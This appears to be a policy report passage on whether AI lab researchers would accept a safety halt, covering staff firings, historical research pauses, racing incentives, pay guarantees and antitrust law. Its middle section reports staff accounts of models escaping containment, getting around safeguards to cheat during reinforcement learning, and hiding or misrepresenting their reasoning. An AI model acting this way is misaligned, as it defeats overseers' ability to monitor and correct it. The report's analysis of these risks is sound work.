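OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may have made other staff less willing to speak, although the company and the researchers disagree about why it happened. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breakout. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit the company had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

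OpenAI accused all three dismissed employees of mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In a later statement reported by ABC News, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

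Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information about the company's newest models to the press, and said they believed their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

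Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

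Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or breaching employees' privacy. The researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. They say the company was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was under way.

The effect on other staff depends more on whether they can tell what is allowed than on who is right. Someone who knows which information is secret can still discuss everything else. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people at OpenAI now had to guess what was allowed, and asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Wang warned colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns. In Granovetter's terms, a fear like that raises thresholds. But the claim that staff are afraid comes from people with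 a personal reason to criticise the company, and nobody has published how many employees have become more cautious.

### What staff told Axios in November

On November 24, Axios published the fullest account so far of what people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought of their employers' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

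The sources' main concerns were that more capable models become better at cheating during reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around their safeguards, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid or misrepresented their written reasoning. Researchers rely on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said their executives did not understand how serious the risks had become.

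An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began with training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and mentioned that it had recently delayed pretraining. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company denies that staff have these fears.

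Axios's sources were anonymous, which is normal for such reporting but limits its effect on their colleagues. An employee who reads that many others are worried still doesn't know whom to approach. The views of two dozen people also don't establish what the majority think, especially as some of them work outside the two companies. Named warnings are more useful for coordination. Hubinger, while working at Anthropic, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. A colleague who agrees with him knows whom to talk to, and can see that he has kept his job.

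Together, these events best fit the disputed stage. The dangers are public, and in September Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But people inside the labs still disagree about whether the problem can be solved without stopping, and outsiders disagree even more. Some features of an internal crisis also remain, because only staff can see how the unreleased models behave. A researcher at OpenAI in December 2026 may therefore know that the industry is worried without knowing what happened on a neighboring team last week.

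### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Scientists have twice publicly agreed to stop a promising line of research, and both cases help test whether open discussion of a danger changes what researchers do. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this could produce bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

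The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched each experiment's precautions to its estimated risk. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH, the American funder of medical research, published official guidelines the next year.

Nobody kept a list of the scientists who took part, but Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, even though many disliked it. Several things made the pause easier to observe. The letter covered only certain experiments, so people could continue most of their research. The signatories included leaders of the laboratories best able to do the work. Most of the field also depended on public funding, and few scientists would have wanted to anger the agencies that paid them.

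A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting, because the main reward for an experiment in academic science is credit for publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the violation. Scientists who complied also knew that their competitors were not getting ahead, at least in public.

But a public pause could not stop secret work. At about this time, the Soviet Union was setting up a hidden biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Berg's statement is therefore best read as a claim about open academic science.

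### The pause on H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out details that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced on January 20, 2012, that they would stop this kind of research for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. The pause lasted a year. Forty researchers declared it over in January 2013, but said that laboratories in the United States or with American funding should wait until the US government had finished its new rules.

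This pause was also narrow. It covered only work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, so researchers could still monitor outbreaks and develop vaccines. Few laboratories had the skills and equipment for the paused experiments, and their leaders had signed on to the pause. The NIH had funded both controversial projects, so it could have withheld money from anyone who ignored the pause.

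Both pauses took place during what this report defines as a disputed stage, without general agreement about the danger. Fouchier and Kawaoka continued to defend their research as safe and useful. James Watson signed the 1974 letter but argued at Asilomar that the restrictions should end. The pauses suggest that researchers may stop before they are convinced of a danger if nearly everyone who could do the work publicly promises to stop too. They are much weaker evidence that acknowledging a danger is enough without such a promise.

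### How the money and competition differ

Frontier labs have far more money at stake than the biologists did. Few scientists in 1974 owned shares in a company that depended on the paused experiments. Genentech, the first major company to use the new methods, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended.

Competition soon put pressure on the rules that followed. In 1977, several teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe for that purpose. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The breach was small, and the dispute was partly about whether final approval had been given, but the breach occurred soon after the research became a race for a product.

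Berg himself doubted that the method would work in a commercial field. In a 2008 Nature article, he advised scientists at public institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

A biologist had to publish to benefit, but an AI lab can train a model in secret and use it to write its own code or improve its next product. Researchers at a lab that halts therefore can't be sure that rivals have stopped. A pause of seven months or a year is also short in a scientific career, but AI companies are often only a few months apart, and a danger from AI may take much longer to resolve.

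Some differences favour the AI labs. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so fewer leaders have to agree than in 1974. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are much easier to notice than a few flasks in a university laboratory. A lab can order its researchers to stop, whereas Berg had to persuade people who didn't work for him.

### When fear of the danger speeds up the work

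An acknowledged crisis could lower share prices and rivals' demand for researchers, but it could also give people new reasons to continue capabilities work. If they believe powerful AI is coming and could be disastrous, they may think it matters even more who builds it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. The Straits Times reports that the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

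A simple example with invented figures shows how this argument becomes stronger as the danger grows. Suppose a careful lab has one rival, whose model would be twice as likely to cause a disaster. If the careful lab keeps racing, it has a 60% chance of finishing first. If it halts alone, the rival certainly finishes first. A joint halt would give both labs time to reduce the risk to half the careful lab's current level.

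| Choice | Chance of disaster if the careful lab's risk is 5% | Chance of disaster if the careful lab's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 7% | 28% |
| Halt alone | 10% | 40% |
| Joint halt | 2.5% | 10% |
| Keep racing, if the race makes both labs 50% riskier | 10.5% | 42% |

Halting alone raises the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points when the danger is small and by 12 points when it is large. A researcher who fully accepts the danger may therefore be more determined to stay on capabilities work than one who thinks it is minor. The benefit of a joint halt also grows, from 4.5 points to 18, so the same researcher should be keener on an agreement.

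The argument for racing is fragile. If competition leaves both labs less time for safety and makes each 50% riskier, as in the last row, racing becomes slightly worse than halting alone. The argument also depends on the careful lab actually being more careful. Staff at two competing labs can both believe this about their own employer, but at least one group must be wrong. The experiment on the Texas lawsuit suggests that people on each side could read the same record and sincerely reach opposite conclusions.

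When Coxon left Anthropic, he said that people there understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do the work themselves despite the risk. He thought that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's argument and Coxon's decision to resign rest on much the same view of the danger, which suggests that agreement about the risk won't settle what researchers should do.

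Rivalry between countries can have a similar effect. The physicist Hans Bethe, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, turned down an invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and argued against it in public the next year. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he changed his mind and joined the work, although he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible. He already knew how destructive it would be, but the war made him more afraid of what would happen if only the Soviet Union had it. AI researchers who see their work as a contest between the United States and China could react the same way.

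Governments might also want capabilities work to continue. If officials saw advanced AI as a source of military power, they could respond to a crisis by asking the labs for stronger systems for defence. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to require companies to put national defence contracts first. The act exempts employment contracts, so the government could require a lab to prioritise defence work but could not use this power to keep a particular researcher there. An appeal to national duty might still persuade many researchers to stay, and those who refused could face more disapproval than they would for turning down an ordinary commercial project.

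Some researchers may also conclude that only a more capable model can solve the safety problem. Anthropic already plans to use AI to speed up its own research, which could include alignment research. Someone who expects the next model to be much better at that work could see finishing that model as the most useful safety project available. This might be right for some tasks, such as searching millions of lines of code for weaknesses. But one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. If so, the lab could not safely rely on the model's help. The belief that safety requires a more capable model is also convenient, because it lets a researcher take the danger seriously without giving up pay, prestige or an interesting problem.

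The argument about rivals is weaker if a halt is easy to reverse. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one lab stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other labs don't follow its example. The lab would lose some time but would not permanently give up the field to a careless rival. Researchers who feared that outcome would have less reason to resign or resist the pause.

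However, someone would have to judge whether the others were really pausing. A rival might announce a pause but continue smaller runs, or delay a project for other reasons and call it caution. Irving acknowledges a related difficulty with conditional agreements, in which companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions. Staff who wanted to return to capabilities work could easily read such evidence as proof that the pause had failed.

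## What companies can arrange before a crisis

A lab sets many of the terms that could make its researchers resist reassignment, including how it pays them, whom it promotes and what it tells recruits. It can change these terms most easily while a halt still seems unlikely and it has money to spend. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* and the comments under it suggest many measures, but describe most of them in a sentence or two, without estimating what they would cost.

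### Cash and share buybacks

One commenter on the post thought labs should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if capabilities work stops, rather than a share of future profits. Staff would then lose less in a halt and have less reason to oppose one. This change would make little difference to a researcher who was the only one reassigned.

If 1,000 employees each receive $2 million of stock a year, as in the earlier example, paying them in cash instead would cost $2 billion a year, whether or not a crisis came. Stock also costs existing shareholders, by diluting their shares, but it doesn't use up the company's cash. Cash also gives people less reason to stay once they have received it, so the company would have to pay some of it in installments over several years, much as stock vests.

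Labs already pay high salaries. In August, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). But no lab has announced plans to shift pay from stock to cash to prepare for a halt.

Another commenter suggested that labs buy back shares their employees already own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, though mainly to let staff turn stock into cash. A buyback reduces what employees can lose in a halt, but it makes them rich enough to leave and uses cash the lab would need if its income fell. It doesn't help with unvested stock, which employees can't sell.

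### What a guaranteed minimum would cost

A lab could also keep paying in stock and promise to make up part of any loss in a halt. Suppose 1,000 employees each have $6 million of unvested stock. The lab promises that if it halts, anyone who stays will receive at least 80% of the stock's pre-crisis value, or $4.8 million, as it vests over three years. The cost is:

cost = number of staff × (guaranteed value − value after the fall)

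The table uses the falls in share price assumed earlier, and adds a case in which the stock becomes worthless.

| Halt during | Fall in share price | Stock still worth, per person | Top-up per person | Cost for 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal crisis | 30% | $4.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 billion |
| Disputed crisis | 50% | $3.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| Acknowledged crisis | 60% | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 billion |
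| Collapse of the company | 100% | $0 | $4.8 million | $4.8 billion |

The guarantee would make the lab's researchers more expensive to hire away. In the earlier example, a rival could recruit a sceptic from a lab that halted in a disputed crisis for $1.5 million. With the guarantee, leaving would cost the sceptic $4.8 million instead of $3 million, so the rival would have to pay $3.3 million. That might help a lab keep its ordinary researchers, but it would hardly deter a rival prepared to offer someone $200 million.

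Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in the autumn of 2026, so it could afford any of the sums in the table, but not much more generous ones. Its employees' stock and options were worth about $235 billion at the offer price, and guaranteeing 80% of that value would cost roughly $95 billion if the shares fell by 60%.

The lab would owe employees the most under the guarantee when it was least able to pay them. By then it might have lost customers and be unable to borrow, while still owing money for data centres. If it became insolvent, most of the promised money would be an ordinary debt, and employees would have to compete with other creditors for it. Employees who foresaw this would not find the guarantee very reassuring.

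The lab could put the money into government bonds in advance and hold them in a trust. American companies often hold executives' deferred pay in a rabbi trust, but creditors can claim that money if the company fails. A trust that creditors can't touch would be safer, though employees might owe tax on the money sooner. Setting aside $4.8 billion would also cost the lab $480 million a year if the bonds earn 4% and it could earn 14% by investing in its own business. That is $480,000 per employee, more than the base salaries Anthropic advertised.

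A guarantee could also give staff a reason to exaggerate a danger. After a general market crash that cut the share price by 60%, for example, each employee would gain $2.4 million if the company declared a safety halt. The lab could reduce this temptation by compensating staff only for share-price falls larger than those of other AI companies, or by having an outside body confirm the reason for the halt. No lab has announced such a guarantee.

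### Early warning

Jurkovic suggests that labs run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen by a given date, and warn staff if a pause is likely within a year. People would then have time to think about other work and would be less likely to react as angrily as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A warning takes very little effort, but it gives opponents time to organise and rivals time to make job offers.

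If a listed company warned 5,000 employees that a halt was likely, all of them might also have to wait until the public knew before selling shares. Even the price in an internal prediction market could be inside information.

A lab can avoid much of this by publishing the conditions under which it would halt. Anthropic once pledged to stop training beyond a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The policy that replaced it allows more flexible responses, Semafor reported. That may lead to better decisions, but it also makes a halt harder for employees to predict. Because a company can withdraw a promise it makes in a policy, staff would have more protection if the lab put promises about pay and leave into their contracts.

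### A role for each researcher

A commenter on Jurkovic's post proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team they would join if the lab paused. This would mostly help by making the new work more interesting to them, because they could choose a safety problem they liked and get to know the team beforehand. The main drawback is the time it would take. If each of 1,000 employees spent two days a year preparing, the lab would lose 2,000 working days, roughly a year's work for nine people.

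The same commenter thought the idea would be difficult to apply because the right roles probably depend on what caused the pause. If outsiders could easily steal a model, the lab would need security engineers. If the model hid its reasoning from testers, the lab would need people who understood how it was trained. A researcher who had prepared for one of these problems might be little help with the other.

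Two reassignments at Anthropic suggest that this objection is serious. Starting in April 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, Fortune (2026) reported. In November, it moved more than 100 technical staff off reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), many of them to alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A list of roles written for the first reassignment would have been little help in the second. But Anthropic managed both, apparently without giving everyone a role in advance, so a lab that isn't in a great hurry may not need a detailed plan.

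A more flexible plan could match people to types of work instead of particular projects. It might assign someone who makes training faster to security if the danger is theft and to monitoring if it is deception. The lab could also rehearse jobs that almost any crisis would require, such as restricting access to the model and working out what happened.

Another commenter thought labs should gradually put more of their resources into safety as models became more dangerous, perhaps eventually half or more. Moving everyone else to safety work in a crisis would then be fairly easy. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, and each experienced safety researcher can supervise three newcomers. If 20 already work on safety, they can take on 60 of the other 180. If 50 do, they can take on all of the other 150. This approach doesn't require the lab to predict the cause of the crisis, but it would slow capabilities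 work for years beforehand, and competitors might not do the same.

### Paid leave, credit and promotion

Some researchers will refuse any safety role, and Jurkovic suggests offering them paid time off. Employees on leave still receive their salary and vesting stock, and they normally can't work for a competitor without resigning, so the lab might keep some people who would otherwise join a rival. Giving 100 of 1,000 employees a year off at the salaries Anthropic advertised would cost $32 million to $40 million, plus any stock that vested that year.

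Researchers who most want to keep training large models would probably quit even if offered paid leave during a halt, since money and free time don't replace the work they enjoy. Others who would have accepted a safety role might take the leave instead. The lab could limit this by offering leave only after someone had tried a safety role for a few months, or by slowing stock vesting during leave. DeepMind has reportedly paid some former staff in Britain not to join rivals, which is similar, but no lab has announced a right to paid leave in a halt.

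To keep reassigned researchers from losing standing, a lab could promise that they would keep their seniority, that promotion panels would count preventing an accident as much as launching a product, and that reports on the crisis would name the people who worked on it. These promises would be easy to make, but staff might doubt them. The managers who made them might have left by the next round of promotions, and researchers tend to judge prestige by who gets the senior jobs. A lab would be more convincing if it promoted several safety researchers to lead large teams before a crisis.

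Promising every reassigned researcher a promotion would devalue promotions, and long-serving safety staff would resent it. Companies might do better to promise a right to return to a comparable capabilities job. That would make reassignment less frightening, but some people would spend their time on safety work waiting for it to end. No lab has publicly promised either.

### Asking recruits about a fall to zero

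A lab can try to hire people who would accept their losses in a halt, rather than change what they would lose. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Interviewers have suggested questions but no fixed script, which may explain the difference.

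Two former employees said the interview hadn't always included this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. One candidate wrote there that they had honestly said they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source familiar with the matter.

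Candidates' answers about whether they would support a costly halt probably don't predict much, because they can guess what the company wants to hear, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates really would support a halt, and all of them say so. If 28 of the other 40 say the same to get the job, 88 people pass, and the interview raises the share of supporters only from 60% to 68%. If only eight of the others pretended, the share would rise to 88%.

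A candidate who answers sincerely may still change their mind, because they don't own the stock yet and may have tens of millions of dollars of it by the time a crisis comes. People also overstate how much they value things when no real money is involved, by a factor of about three across the 29 experiments that John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined. Among employees in general, even a stated intention to quit only modestly predicts who leaves.

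The question may be more useful for warning recruits than for screening them. Someone who joins after hearing it can't easily complain later that they weren't told a halt was possible, and people who hate the idea may decide to work elsewhere. But if the company turns people away for honest answers, it will favour those who lie convincingly. It could learn more from a choice with real consequences, such as offering recruits slightly less pay in return for guaranteed minimum pay during a halt, though this would also appeal to people who were just cautious with money.

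Recruits can also influence other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. If he is right, recruits who praised one lab's pause guarantee could lead others to offer one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite such reasons to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

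### Agreements not to recruit

None of these measures stops a rival from making a better offer. Labs could agree not to recruit from a lab that had halted capabilities work, but American competition law makes such an agreement very risky.

In September 2010, the US Department of Justice settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. Senior executives at pairs of these companies had agreed not to approach each other's employees, except that the agreement between Google and Intuit restricted only Google. Google's hiring manual had a "Do Not Cold Call" list. According to the department's announcement, *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies*, the settlement banned the companies for five years from any agreement that stopped them from competing for employees. Mondaq reports that the complaint treated the agreements as illegal per se, so a court would not consider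 any justification for them. In 2015, a judge approved a $415 million settlement between four of the companies and their employees.

The department objected that the agreements had no limits on place, type of job, product or time, so they were broader than any genuine collaboration needed. A narrower agreement might have a better chance of being allowed. For example, two labs investigating a danger together could agree not to hire each other's investigators for six months. But that would cover only a few researchers, and not the sceptics most likely to leave.

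A lab can lawfully choose not to recruit from a competitor that has halted, but only if it decides on its own, without any understanding between the two. It would be giving up a chance to get ahead. Any limit on recruiting would also lower researchers' pay and could trap worried staff at a careless lab.

### The 2026 dispute over a joint halt

A joint halt would weaken rivals' offers without restricting recruitment, because no lab in the agreement could offer researchers work on large training runs. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint halt also has legal problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without weighing them.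 A promise by several labs to stop developing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. A lab that pauses alone has made no agreement and is fairly safe, while a formal pact between labs carries the most risk. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and tell labs when to pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but points out that one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

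Safety may not be a valid defence either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might give more weight to the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this would need government support, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

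Six days after the essay, four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other subscribers. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

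The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they cite the July statement in which AI employees asked for help to slow automated research. That statement made it easier for researchers to discuss a slowdown, but now that it is being used as evidence against their employers, company lawyers may be more nervous about the next one. The court does not seem to have ruled on the claim yet. Public support for an idea is weaker evidence than a signed pact, but OpenAI's policy chief also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

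Opinion on antitrust relief is mostly sceptical. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

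Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan.

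Labs may already have more room to cooperate than this debate suggests, as the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. A 1984 law, for example, limits the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. Labs could probably use it to study a danger together, but it doesn't cover an agreement to stop other research.

### What a government could do

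Congress could require every lab to stop when its models reached a defined level of danger. Felstead thinks this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would probably also reduce competition for researchers more than a voluntary halt would. Guidance from federal agencies would be quicker but weaker. A business review letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit.

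Governments can also punish a company that secretly continues capabilities work. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to labs that employees have, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Researchers at a halted lab would have less reason to fear that competitors were getting ahead if they could trust such inspections.

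A government could also fund a pay guarantee if a lab's value collapsed, since the government's ability to pay doesn't depend on one company's stock price. During the pandemic, the British government initially paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had nothing for them to do, up to £2,500 a month. AI researchers earn far more than that, and voters might object to protecting the fortunes of people who had helped create the danger. Covering part of the researchers' salaries while they did safety work would probably be easier to defend than making up their stock losses.

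Such laws would have to exist before the crisis to help much in its first weeks. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress would soon require labs to stop, and Donald Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September. In November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A national law would leave foreign labs free to continue, and a government that wanted AI for military purposes might not want its own labs to stop.
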